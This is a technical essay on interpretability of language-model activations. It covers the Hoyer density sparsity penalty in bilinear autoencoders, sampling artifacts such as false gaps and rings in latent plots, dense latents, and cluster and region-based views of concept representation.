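Both papers list about 8 million training tokens, but the other figures in the same tables multiply to 16.8 million. Dooms and Gauderis give 16 million elsewhere in their 2025 paper, so the larger figure is probably right for that paper. The right figure for the 2026 paper is less clear. It describes a composite autoencoder, trained for an online viewer on about 64 million tokens, as having been trained eight times longer than the standard run. That fits 8 million tokens, but not the number of steps in the table.

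Both figures are small. Dooms and Gauderis say they lacked the computing power to train on billions of tokens. When they trained a larger autoencoder on 256 million tokens, its results kept improving throughout. The autoencoders used for the published plots therefore probably hadn't finished learning, and longer training might change some of their latents.

### Hoyer density

A low reconstruction error does not make a latent selective. The standard penalty on the sum of the activations encourages selectivity, but shrinking every activation always lowers the penalty, and some latents end up at zero on all inputs. Both papers on bilinear autoencoders instead use a penalty that ignores the overall size of the activations.

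For one latent, let a be the list of its activations on n tokens. Then

density(a) = (‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the activations and ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a single token has all the activation, the two are equal and the density is 0. If all tokens have the same activation, their ratio is √n and the density is 1.

Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on 100 of 10,000 tokens and 0 on the rest. The sum is 100 and the root of the sum of squares is 10, so their ratio is 10. Since √10,000 = 100, the density is (10 − 1)/(100 − 1) ≈ 0.09. It would be the same if the activation were 50 on those 100 tokens. *DeepHoyer* (2019), which applies the ratio to the weights of neural networks, notes that the ratio is smallest anywhere along an axis, where only one entry is non-zero, while the sum is smallest only at the origin.

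Dooms and Gauderis state that if only k of n entries are non-zero, the density is at most k/n. For the example, this would be 0.01, but their own formula gives 0.09. The correct maximum is

(√k − 1) / (√n − 1)

because the sum of k numbers is at most √k times the root of the sum of their squares. The same inequality with k = n keeps the measure between 0 and 1, as *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) points out. For large numbers, the maximum is close to the square root of k/n. This affects how to read the published values. With the default penalty, the average density in the 2025 paper was about 0.2. If the active tokens all had equal activations, that would correspond to roughly 4% of tokens, and not to 20%. A latent whose activations follow a bell curve around zero has a density of about 0.8.

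The measure comes from Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, which uses it to control how sparse the parts are when it splits data into additive parts. Hoyer's version equals 1 minus the density, so the sparsest list scores 1. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and Hoyer's met all but one. It fails the requirement that joining two copies of a list should not change its sparsity. For example, 100 equally active tokens among 10,000 give a density of 0.091, while 200 among 20,000 give 0.094. The difference is negligible at this size, but densities from very short lists are not comparable with densities from long ones.

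The full loss adds the density to the reconstruction error:

loss = error + α × average density of the latents

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, with defaults of 0.1 in 2025 and 0.3 in 2026, and it rises gradually over the first 256 steps so that reconstruction takes priority early on. (The 2025 formula adds up the densities of all the latents, but the accompanying code averages them. With 16,384 latents, the difference is large.)

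This penalty acts on how each latent's activation is spread over tokens. It does not directly limit how many latents are active for one token, a number that TopK fixes. Training computes the density separately for each batch, which has 8,192 tokens in the 2026 set-up. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens is missing from most batches, and in those batches the penalty acts only on the background activity of that concept's latent.

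Dooms and colleagues subtract a learned offset from each latent's activations before computing the density. For example, a latent that is 0.5 on 9,900 tokens and 0.7 on the other 100 has a density of 0.999, since its activations are nearly equal. Subtracting an offset of 0.5 leaves only 100 nonzero activations, and the density falls to 0.09. The penalty therefore favours latents that have nearly the same value on most tokens, whatever that value is. The viewer's formula for density leaves out the offset, so a latent can look dense there even though its density was low during training.

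### The 2025 plots

Because D is dense, Dooms and Gauderis had to search for groups of base latents after training. They began with DᵀD, which has an entry for every pair of base latents. A large entry, positive or negative, means the two latents contribute to the same mixtures.

For each base latent, the researchers raised its row of entries to the fourth power and computed the Hoyer density of the result. The fourth power makes weak connections negligible. For example, entries of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 become 1, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.0001. A row with several strong entries of similar size keeps a relatively high density, while the density of a row with a single strong entry falls to almost zero. High-density rows became the candidates for multi-dimensional structure. Because this search deliberately favours groups, the plots are not a random sample of latents.

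They then took the ten largest entries in a candidate row and combined the corresponding base latents into one composite latent, using a weighted sum. The three most prominent eigenvectors of its matrix became the axes of the plot. They ranked 256,000 inputs by activation strength and plotted the projections of the top 64,000 onto these axes.

The colour of a point in these plots shows the square root of the sum of the squares of the ten separate activations, not the activation of the composite latent. If two of the ten activations are 3 and −3 with equal weights, and the other eight are zero, the two cancel in the composite latent but give a strength of about 4.2. A brightly coloured point can therefore have a composite activation close to zero.

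### The 2026 viewer

Each row of the sparse matrix C already defines a composite latent, so there is no need to search for groups. Dooms and colleagues published a viewer with a page for each of the 8,192 latents in the autoencoder trained on about 64 million tokens. The main plot on each page uses the three eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the largest magnitude. Around it, the page shows all the eigenvalues, the six contexts with the strongest activation of each sign, and the 20 latents whose eigenvectors span the most similar space.

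The points come from about 8 million tokens. Plotting them all would hide any structure behind the many tokens near the centre, so the viewer draws a random sample in which a token's chance of selection is roughly proportional to the fourth power of its activation's size. A token with ten times the activation of another is therefore about 10,000 times as likely to appear. If 80,000 of the 8 million tokens have an activation of 1 and the rest have 0.1, the stronger tokens are 1% of the data but about 99% of a small sample.

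Two of the statistics on each page help to judge whether three axes are enough. The effective rank estimates how many eigenvalues matter:

effective rank = (|λ₁| + |λ₂| + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For eigenvalues of 4, 2, −1 and 1, the magnitudes add to 8 and the squares to 22, so the effective rank is 8²/22 ≈ 2.9. Four equal eigenvalues would give 4. The formula is the square of the ratio in Hoyer's measure. *Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* (2023) uses it under the name Hoyer-Square and notes that it ranges from 1 for the sparsest list of n values to n for the densest.

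The captured share is the fraction of the total magnitude that belongs to the three plotted eigenvectors, here (4 + 2 + 1)/8 = 0.875. The eigenvalues −1 and 1 tie for third place. The choice between them affects the plot, because the activation falls along the eigenvector for −1 and rises along the one for 1, but the captured share is the same either way.

### False gaps and false rings

Both methods underrepresent weakly activating tokens, which can create shapes that are absent from the data. In the simplest case, the tokens are spread evenly along a line, with projections from −1 to 1, and the latent's activation is the square of the projection. Keeping the quarter with the highest activations leaves only the tokens with projections above 0.75 or below −0.75. The plot then shows two clusters separated by a wide gap that isn't in the data.

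Sampling tokens in proportion to the fourth power of their activation has a similar but more gradual effect. The activation is already the square of the token's projection, so a token's chance of being plotted grows with the eighth power of its projection. The middle half of the line, from −0.5 to 0.5, contains half of the tokens but only about 0.2% of the plotted points.

This problem is more serious for some latents than others. Dooms and Gauderis examined 128,000 activations of one latent, which responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her", and found that 99% were smaller than 0.00002. Keeping the top quarter here removes only part of the central cloud, and the hole is too small to see. The risk is greater for a latent with many intermediate activations. They give the example of a latent for conditional clauses, which responds most strongly to "if". They warn that the gap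 in its plot may be illusory, because the plot leaves out tokens with low activations.

In two dimensions, the same selection can turn a filled disc into a ring. Suppose the tokens form a round, bell-shaped cloud in the plane of two eigenvectors, and the latent is the sum of the two squared projections. The quarter of tokens with the highest activations lie more than 1.67 standard deviations from the centre, so a plot of them shows a ring. If tokens are instead sampled in proportion to the fourth power of their activation, the points are densest about 2.8 standard deviations out. Tokens within one standard deviation of the centre make up 39% of the data but only about 0.02% of the plotted points. Someone who saw only the plot could easily mistake the disc for a circular manifold.

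A hole made in this way is centred on the origin, where the latent is zero, so it could not by itself produce a ring that lies to one side, such as the off-centre circle that Dooms and Gauderis found for the first digits of years. If a ring surrounds the origin, the plot alone does not show whether the weighting produced the hole. The simplest check is to project an unweighted sample of tokens onto the same axes and see whether the middle is still empty.

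### What three axes leave out

Dooms and Gauderis argue that because the projection is linear, any structure visible in a plot must be present in the original activation vectors. Apart from the effects of selection, this is right for separations, since two groups that are apart in the plot are also apart in the full space. But the plot can hide structure that exists in the full space. Two clusters that differ only along the fourth eigenvector will land on top of each other. A ring in the plane of the third and fourth eigenvectors will look like a line segment, because the plot shows only one of its two dimensions.

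A low captured share is a warning that this could be happening. A latent with 30 equal eigenvalues has an effective rank of 30 and a captured share of 0.1, and any choice of three axes for it is arbitrary. A high share can also mislead, because it depends only on the latent's matrix, not on how the tokens vary. If the tokens hardly vary along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, that eigenvector has little to do with the differences in activation between them.

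The captured share also does not measure how much of the activation vector the plot shows. Three axes contain on average 0.3% of the squared length of a random vector in 1,024 dimensions. Even when the captured share is 1, the plot shows only the small part of the vector that affects the latent, and two tokens at the same point may differ greatly in the rest of their activation vectors.

### Axes from weights and axes from prompts

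A more common way to plot a concept is to use a template sentence. To study the days of the week, a researcher could write the same sentence seven times with a different day in each, record the activation vector for each day, and apply principal component analysis. This finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, and the first two or three become the axes of the plot.

The axes depend on which prompts the researcher chose. Suppose the days have a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another. The first axis will follow the direction with the variance of 4. If the researcher also puts the sentences into the past and future tense, and this adds a variance of 9 along the other direction, the first axis will follow that one instead. The plot will then mainly show tense, even though the language model has not changed.

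A small set of prompts also makes the result look better than it is. After the method subtracts their average, seven points span at most six dimensions, so the first three axes must account for at least half of the variance even if the days have no special arrangement. Subtracting the average also moves the origin to the middle of the chosen prompts, whereas plots of a latent's eigenvectors keep the original origin and so can show that a shape is off-centre.

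Dooms and Gauderis argue that, unlike principal component analysis, their method finds manifolds reproducibly from the autoencoder's weights alone. This is true of the axes once training has finished, since anyone with the same weights will compute the same eigenvectors. But the weights came from training on a particular body of text, and another training run can produce different latents. The plotted points also depend on data, since they are activation vectors for particular tokens, and the method selects them by their activation.

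Templated prompts avoid that last problem because every prompt appears in the plot, so a gap between two days cannot come from dropping weak activations. But a researcher has to suspect a concept before writing prompts for it, whereas a latent's eigenvectors can reveal an arrangement that nobody was looking for.

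## The common picture: a cloud near zero and a few strong directions

Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidate latents, and most of the plots showed a large cloud near zero with arms of points extending from it in one or a few directions. Tokens in the cloud have little to do with the latent's concept, while tokens in the arms express it to varying degrees. This is roughly what the linear representation hypothesis predicts, but both the cloud and the arms can also arise in other ways.

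### Why most tokens are near zero

Any one concept is absent from most tokens, and in a high-dimensional space the projections of those tokens onto the concept's direction are usually small. The squared projections of a vector of length 1 onto 1,024 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/1,024, and a typical projection is about 1/32, or 0.03. In a plot with three such axes, an unrelated token would be about 0.05 from the origin, out of a maximum of 1. A squared latent would give that token an activation of about 0.001.

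Many directions fall below this average, because activation vectors extend much further along some directions than others. If a vector had 90% of its squared length along 24 directions, the other 1,000 directions would split the remaining 10%, for an average squared projection of 0.0001.

The picture can be off-centre. In one of Dooms and Gauderis's plots, the arm for the phrase "at the" runs to one side of the origin. A component that all activation vectors share could cause this. For example, if the shared component had a projection of 0.2 onto the second axis, an arm along the first axis would shift sideways by 0.2.

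### The possessive-pronoun latent

The cloud can be much tighter than these averages suggest. For example, the latent for possessive pronouns has 99% of its activations below 0.00002. If this latent multiplies the projections onto two perpendicular unit vectors, random activation vectors would give products of about 0.001, and only about 6.5% of the products would be below 0.00002. Much shorter vectors would shrink all the activations, but the latent's matrix is also used to rebuild the table of products, so the latent would then contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction. More likely, training found directions along which ordinary tokens have very small projections.

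A sparsity penalty may have helped to produce this result, but the paper is inconsistent about whether there was one. According to the text, the autoencoder had no sparsity penalty, but the caption gives α = 1, the strongest penalty in the experiments. Without a penalty, training would only have reduced the reconstruction error, and the tight cloud would be good evidence that the language model itself barely uses these directions for most tokens. If α was 1, training pushed the latent towards this kind of histogram, so the histogram would show only that such selective latents are possible.

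The caption is probably right. If the remaining 1% of tokens have nearly all the activation, the latent's density is at most about 0.1. Dooms and Gauderis describe the shape of this histogram as representative of other latents, which could hardly be true of the autoencoder without a penalty, because its average density was about 0.6.

Even so, the penalty is not the only source of sparsity. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 lowered the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without making the reconstruction of the activation vectors any worse. Stronger penalties did increase the error, so some of the selectivity at α = 1 comes from allowing a less accurate reconstruction.

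### Near zero and exactly zero

A standard autoencoder hides the cloud by setting small activations to exactly zero. Suppose an unrelated token has a projection of 0.03 onto a latent's direction. A squared latent gives it an activation of 0.0009, but a ReLU latent with a bias of −0.1 gives exactly zero. JumpReLU also gives exact zeros, and He and colleagues point out that it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Dooms and Gauderis trained a TopK baseline with K = 50, so at most 50 of its latents are above zero for any token.

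The difference comes from the encoder, since the activation vectors can be the same in every case. A histogram of a ReLU latent's weighted sums before the threshold could show the same peak of small values. An exact zero therefore means only that the sum did not pass the threshold, which can happen even when a concept is weakly present.

Small activations can also matter for reconstruction. If the latents' matrices have size 1 and do not overlap, 16,384 activations of 0.001 have the same combined effect as a single activation of about 0.13. When Dooms and Gauderis added a TopK threshold to bilinear latents, they needed K above 500 for competitive reconstruction, possibly because a table of products has a term for every pair of concepts as well as one for each concept. A token with 32 concepts has 32 squares and 496 pairs, for a total of 528 terms.

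### What forms an arm

If a concept is a direction, tokens with more of the concept lie further along it. For activation vectors of length 1, a squared latent's activation is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the latent's direction. A token with a projection of 0.5 has an activation of 0.25, about 250 times that of a typical unrelated token. Halving the projection divides the activation by four, so activations fall quickly towards the cloud.

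Position along an arm is harder to interpret in the 2026 viewer, because Dooms and colleagues kept the original lengths of the activation vectors. A point may lie far out because the concept makes up much of the vector, or because the whole vector is long.

Dooms and colleagues group lines and cones together as the simplest of the four patterns they describe. Their examples are latent 6885, which responds to specific years, and latent 7552, which responds to the token "c". But lines and cones can have different causes. The unrelated parts of an activation vector move its point sideways by about 0.03 along each axis, however strong the concept is, which turns a ray into a rod of roughly constant thickness. A cone gets wider further out, which suggests that the concept's own direction varies slightly between tokens. This could happen if each year had its own direction, close to one that all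 years share.

### Several arms in one plot

A latent in a bilinear autoencoder takes the same value at opposite points, x and −x, so it can have arms on both sides of the origin. If two concepts have exactly opposite directions, no latent in the autoencoder can separate them.

A composite latent can also combine directions that are at other angles to each other. The latent in the earlier example adds the squared projections onto two directions about 53 degrees apart. The first axis of its plot lies halfway between them, so tokens for the two concepts would form arms about 27 degrees to either side of that axis. For vectors of length 1, the latent's activation is 1.36 along either arm and 1.6 halfway between them. Selecting tokens by activation would therefore favour the space between the arms, so the selection would not be the cause of a gap there.

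The training objective can make it worthwhile for two concepts to share a latent. Suppose each concept is active on 1% of tokens, the two are never active on the same token, and their activations are equal. In separate latents, each has a density of about 0.10. A single latent for both has a density of about 0.14 and frees the other latent for a third concept. The combined latent is still inactive on 98% of tokens, so its plot still has a large cloud near zero.

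### Whether a shared latent means a shared concept

Dooms and Gauderis plotted the first four latents to avoid hand-picking examples. One latent responds to "world", "global" and "international" on one side, and to "believe", "think" and "feel" on the other. The researchers suspect that the two groups lie in a similar subspace but have no deeper connection in meaning.

This is plausible because superposition can put unrelated concepts in opposite directions if they rarely occur together. A single token is unlikely to be both "world" and "believe", so the two groups would seldom interfere. Later layers of the language model could still distinguish them, because a weighted sum has opposite signs on the two sides. Only the quadratic latent loses the sign, and we can recover it by splitting the tokens by the sign of their projection and reading the two groups separately.

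Dooms and colleagues show a latent that responds to years and interpret its plot as several linear subspaces in superposition. They observe the same thing in many cone latents, where directions that are not perpendicular share one latent. All the arms of the year latent contain years, so it is reasonable to think they share a concept, while the arms of latent 7552 may share only the token "c".

The evidence for a common concept in these cases comes from the tokens, because the geometry of unrelated concepts in superposition can look the same. A pairing that reappeared in several training runs would be somewhat better evidence, although superposition in the language model could also make an accidental pairing reappear. A more direct test would change the activation vectors along one arm and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected for a common concept. Both papers on bilinear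 autoencoders leave such causal experiments to future work.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some latents do not fit the common picture because they are dense, meaning active on a large share of tokens. Dooms and Gauderis found that about 2% of latents remained dense even with the strongest penalty. They trained one version of the autoencoder to order its latents so that the first few alone would reconstruct much of the input. The dense latents moved to the front, which suggests that they contribute a lot to the reconstruction.

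Dooms and colleagues report that about 10% of the latents in the 2026 viewer are dense. When they displayed the first few latents as an unselected sample, they skipped two for being dense and uninteresting. The two percentages are not comparable, because the autoencoders differ in language model, mixing and penalty strength, and the viewer's densities leave out the offsets.

Researchers have studied dense latents more closely in standard autoencoders. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked whether dense latents are by-products of training or correspond to something in the language model. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

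In their main experiment, they trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from the activation vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense latents. The result was the same for two dictionary sizes, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

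This is good evidence that dense latents come from particular directions in the activation vectors, but weaker evidence that those directions have a function. Because dense latents may account for more of the variation in the vectors than an equal number of other latents, a comparison that removed equal amounts of variation would have been stricter.

Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. They compared each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and took the highest product as the latent's score. If both similarities are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Such pairs are expected because a standard autoencoder needs two latents to cover both ends of a line. *High Frequency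 Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract on the same subject, adds that the two latents in a pair are never active together. It also reports that different random starting points lead to the same subspace but different individual latents.

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents into six classes:

| Class | What the latents follow | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
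| Context-binding | The idea that is currently active in a passage | Pushing activations along the direction shifts the generated text towards that idea |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of next token | Removing some of them changes how uncertain the model's prediction is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
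| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" | Word class predicts activity with a score of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5 |
| PCA | The direction along which activation vectors vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

Many of these signals are relevant to almost every token, so we should expect their latents to be dense. To predict a full stop, for example, a model has to track its rough position in the sentence at every token. The classes also vary by layer. Latents for sentence and paragraph position are common before layer 10, while alphabet latents are dense only at the end of the network.

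The context-binding latents are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a direction has one fixed meaning. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer; in another, it seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. For the 11 pairs that steered the model best, a language-model judge compared the generated text with other passages that activated the latents. The judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. This fits the interpretation that the direction stands for different ideas in different texts, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out an abstract property that is hard to name. Squaring a latent would lose the distinction that such a pair makes.

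A dense latent can therefore have a function even if its strongest examples seem unrelated. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, found almost no clearly interpretable latents among those that were active most often. Its test is to pick out, from five stretches of sequence, the one that doesn't activate the latent, and a latent counts as interpretable if accuracy reaches 50%. The nullspace latents of Sun and colleagues are also hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them, but removing one pair noticeably changed the uncertainty of the model's predictions.

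Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. Most of their interpretations come from one model, Gemma 2 2B. It is still unknown whether the dense latents of bilinear autoencoders fall into the same classes.

### What a weak activation means

If a latent responds strongly to possessive pronouns, a weak activation could mean that the token expresses the same concept slightly, expresses a related one, or has nothing to do with either. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) favours the last explanation. It notes that activations tend to be larger when the angle between the activation vector and the latent's encoder direction is smaller, so a small activation probably means that the latent has not detected anything. It recommends ignoring activations below a minimum.

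A calculation shows why this is often but not always right. In 1,024 dimensions, a projection of 0.1 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero for a random vector of length 1. Only about 0.14% of random vectors have a projection at least that large in either direction, so for any single token it looks like a real signal. But among the 8 million tokens from which the 2026 viewer draws its points, about 11,000 would reach this level by chance. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would account for only 80, so most activations at this level would be accidental even if every token with the concept reached it. At a projection of 0.2, we would expect no accidental cases. For a squared latent, these projections correspond to activations of 0.01 and 0.04, so the change from mostly noise to mostly signal can be quite abrupt. Real activation vectors are not random, and overlap between related concepts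 would make the change more gradual.

Most of the published evidence suggests that strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones, though not all of it tests this directly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that early work found latents very interpretable, especially at their highest activations. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies a model that links images and text, follows earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet in attributing low activations to reconstruction rather than meaning. *From What to How* (2025) found that latents of a similar model were easier to interpret when their five highest activations were larger. But this compares different latents, so it does not show whether a single latent's weak activations are less meaningful than its strong ones.

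*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) provides a better comparison. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of part of a network from its input instead of rebuilding the input. The researchers divided each latent's activations into ten levels and had a language model write one explanation of the latent using four examples from each level. They measured how well the explanation identified further examples at each level. Accuracy fell less at the lower levels for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. How much a weak activation means therefore depends partly on the method that produced the latent, so a single rule for discarding weak activations would not suit every method.

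These findings only partly carry over to bilinear autoencoders. A weak activation in a thresholded autoencoder has passed the threshold, while the cloud of a bilinear latent also includes the tokens that a threshold would set to zero. So the average point in the cloud probably means even less than a weak activation in a standard autoencoder.

However, some weaker activations between the cloud and the end of an arm do make sense. One of the first four latents in the 2025 paper responds most strongly to a comma followed by "and". Tokens where only the comma or only "and" appears, followed by a noun, lie on either side of the points for the full pattern. Their position in the plot reflects which part of the pattern they match.

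## Separated clusters

Separated clusters suggest that a latent's tokens fall into distinct kinds, unlike position along an arm, which shows how strongly a token expresses a concept. A description based only on the latent's strongest examples may then cover just one kind.

Dooms and Gauderis give the example of a latent for subordinating conjunctions, words such as "because" and "although" that introduce a dependent clause. They describe "sharply separated clusters" in the text, but in the caption they list the same plot among those that suggest linear concepts. Dooms and colleagues define the pattern more strictly, as discrete groups without linear structure. Their latent 1972 responds to references to the United States and has a small cluster around each token in "U.S.". Latent 152 separates instances of "said" by context.

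### Where clusters come from

The simplest source of clusters is the vocabulary. A language model starts from a fixed vector for each token and its layers add to that vector, so different tokens start at different points and may stay apart. Because no token lies halfway between "U" and "S", we should expect a gap between their clusters, whatever the model represents about the United States.

Every instance of the token "said" starts from the same vector, so the differences between the clusters of latent 152 must come from the preceding text, not the vocabulary. This makes the clusters more informative about what the model has computed, although the contexts may themselves fall into separate types. For example, "said" either follows a quotation mark or doesn't.

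Clusters can also come from mutually exclusive categories, such as countries. We can test whether clusters represent countries or tokens by comparing different words for the same country. "America" and "U.S." should fall in the same cluster if clusters represent countries, and in different clusters if they represent tokens. One of the plots hand-picked by Dooms and colleagues, probably of latent 1972, suggests a mixture of the two. Its inactive points are other locations, so the latent separates one country from other places, while the small clusters among the active points group them by word.

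### Opposite signs on related groups

Some latents are positive on one group of tokens and negative on a related group, a pattern Dooms and colleagues call "subset". Latent 190 separates different uses of "for". A plot that is probably of this latent shows positive activations for "for instance" and "for example" and negative activations for other uses. Latent 3021 separates instances of "in" by whether the next token is a time or a location.

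Because of the antipodal symmetry of bilinear latents, the two groups cannot lie at opposite ends of a line through the origin. Suppose the first coordinate measures whether the token is "for", the second measures the kind of context, and the latent is their product, x₁x₂:

| Token | Position | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "for" in "for example" | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.15 |
| "for" in another context | (0.5, −0.3) | −0.15 |
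| A different word in a similar context | (0, 0.3) | 0 |

The second coordinate alone would separate the two uses of "for", so this separation is linear. The product also makes the latent zero for every token other than "for".

Opposite pairs in standard autoencoders, by contrast, lie nearly on one line. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found atoms for the image model DINOv2 that point in nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts.

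The activation vectors for latent 3021 also cannot be sorted perfectly by next token, because the vector for "in" depends only on the text up to that word. It can reflect the model's prediction of the next token, but not which token actually follows. After "She was born in", for example, both "1950" and "Paris" are plausible, and the activation vector is identical in the two cases.

Opposite-sign latents are also especially prone to false gaps, because the activation passes through zero between the two groups and the viewer rarely shows tokens with activations near zero. If the instances of "for" in the example were spread evenly between the two positions, half of them would lie in the middle half of that range, but only about 3% of the plotted points would.

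### Clusters and the linear hypothesis

Clusters are compatible with the idea that concepts are directions. Consider three groups of tokens arranged in two ways:

- In the first arrangement, the groups lie at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from the origin along one direction. They could be three levels of a single concept, and one number per token is enough to tell them apart.
- In the second, they lie at (0.8, 0, 0), (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8). They could be three concepts that never occur together, each with its own direction. A linear latent with a threshold of 0.4 can isolate each group, but describing all of them takes several directions.

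The linear representation hypothesis allows both, because it constrains the directions of concepts but not how their strengths are distributed. A concept that is either fully present or absent produces two clusters on a single line. The two descriptions of the conjunction plot, whose caption mentions superposition, are also compatible, because the clusters may be sharply separated and each may still have its own direction.

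Clusters would count against the hypothesis only if further evidence showed that the arrangement does not break down into simpler parts, which is what the irreducibility tests of Engels and colleagues examine. Dooms and colleagues argue more narrowly that linear atoms could cover the points in their clustered latents but would lose the grouping. A standard autoencoder might have one latent for each cluster, with nothing in the code to indicate that the latents belong together. Their argument is for a more convenient description, and it could be right even if every cluster lies along a direction.

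### Testing whether a gap is real

A gap in a plot can appear because the method dropped weakly activating tokens, because the text contained no intermediate cases, or because the model sorts its inputs into separate groups. Different checks can distinguish these causes.

An unweighted sample removes the first possibility but may contain few of the tokens of interest. If "said" makes up one token in 1,000, a sample of 64,000 tokens contains only about 64 instances. A better method is to collect every instance of "said" and plot them all, whatever their activation. This selection doesn't depend on the latent, so it can't leave out the points between groups.

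A researcher can test whether a gap exists only because the text lacked intermediate cases by writing some. For latent 3021, these could be a series of sentences in which a place becomes steadily more likely after "in" and a time less likely. If the points move gradually from one cluster to the other, the gap reflects which sentences are common in the training text. If they stay in one cluster and then jump, the model probably makes a sharp distinction. This test does not work for clusters based on the vocabulary, because there are no intermediate tokens.

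Comparing the latent's axes with random directions shows whether those axes separate the clusters unusually well. Suppose the centres of two clusters are 0.5 apart, and the tokens in each cluster have a standard deviation of 0.03 along every axis. Along the line between the centres, the clusters are about 17 standard deviations apart. Along a random direction in 1,024 dimensions, the typical distance between the centres is 0.5/√1,024 ≈ 0.016, about half a standard deviation, so the clusters overlap. If the same groups separated just as clearly along random directions, their separation along the latent's axes would be weak evidence that those axes are special.

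Shuffling tests whether the axes are related. It randomly reassigns the positions along each axis among the tokens, separately for each axis. This keeps the distribution along every axis but removes any relationship between axes. Four clusters at the corners of a square remain after shuffling if they come from two independent yes-or-no properties, one per axis. If the original plot has clusters at only three corners, shuffling adds one at the fourth, which shows that the two properties are related.

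A shuffled or random baseline detects false gaps only if its points are selected in the same way as the real data. For example, a researcher could generate a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average and correlations as the real activation vectors, compute the latent's activation at each point, and select points as the viewer does. Any clusters in the resulting plot would come from the method. Neither paper on bilinear autoencoders reports such a check for its clusters, so it is unknown how many of the gaps are real.

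### Regions around landmarks

If real clusters are common, it may be better to think of a concept as a bounded region around a typical example than as a direction. Moving an activation vector too far would then take it out of the region, and it would no longer represent the concept, whereas moving it further along a direction would always add more of the concept.

Fel and colleagues propose a version of the region view for DINOv2, which divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a token. In their account, a token's activation vector is a sum of several mixtures, each a blend of a few landmark points called archetypes. A patch of fur might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. The weights in each mixture are non-negative and add up to 1, so the mixture always lies between its archetypes. Mixtures of two archetypes fill a line segment,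 and mixtures of three fill a triangle. Adding every point of one such shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, so Fel and colleagues call their proposal the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis.

They arrived at it by first testing the linear view. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 atoms on activation vectors of 768 entries, allowing an average of eight active latents per token. To make the atoms reproducible, they required each to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. They approximated those vectors with 128,000 cluster centres from 1.4 million images. The autoencoder accounted for more than 88% of the variance.

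The atoms were less evenly spread than the linear view would suggest. Most pairs overlapped only slightly, but more of them pointed in similar directions than in a random dictionary, and the atoms were concentrated in fewer dimensions. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the concentration could have another explanation. If the activation vectors vary more along some directions, the autoencoder will place more atoms there to reduce its error, which could happen whether concepts are directions or regions.

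Their second argument comes from how attention works. An attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, which gives a sum of mixtures, as the hypothesis requires. But the vectors that a head averages change with each image, so attention doesn't guarantee mixtures of fixed landmarks such as "rabbit" and "fluffy".

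The hypothesis also does not imply gaps. A plot will show clusters at the corners of a shape if most tokens lie near the archetypes, or a filled polygon if the tokens are spread throughout the shape.

### Fitting regions to language models

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted regions directly to the activation vectors of language models. They used a mixture of factor analysers, an older statistical method that describes the data as many overlapping Gaussian clouds. Each cloud has a centre and a few directions along which it is stretched. An activation vector x in cloud k is approximately

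x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre, the columns of Wₖ are the cloud's own directions, and z gives the position along them. Training adjusts the clouds to make the observed activation vectors as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues trained 12 such mixtures on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The mixtures had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten directions each, and each mixture learned from 100 million activation vectors.

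Some regions were narrow, such as one centred on the token "National", whose directions separated uses related to sports leagues from those related to political bodies. Others were broad, such as a region for film genres. Increasing the number of regions made a larger share of them narrow in Gemma, but most remained broad in Llama even with 32,000 regions. How much activation vectors cluster by token rather than by theme therefore seems to differ between models.

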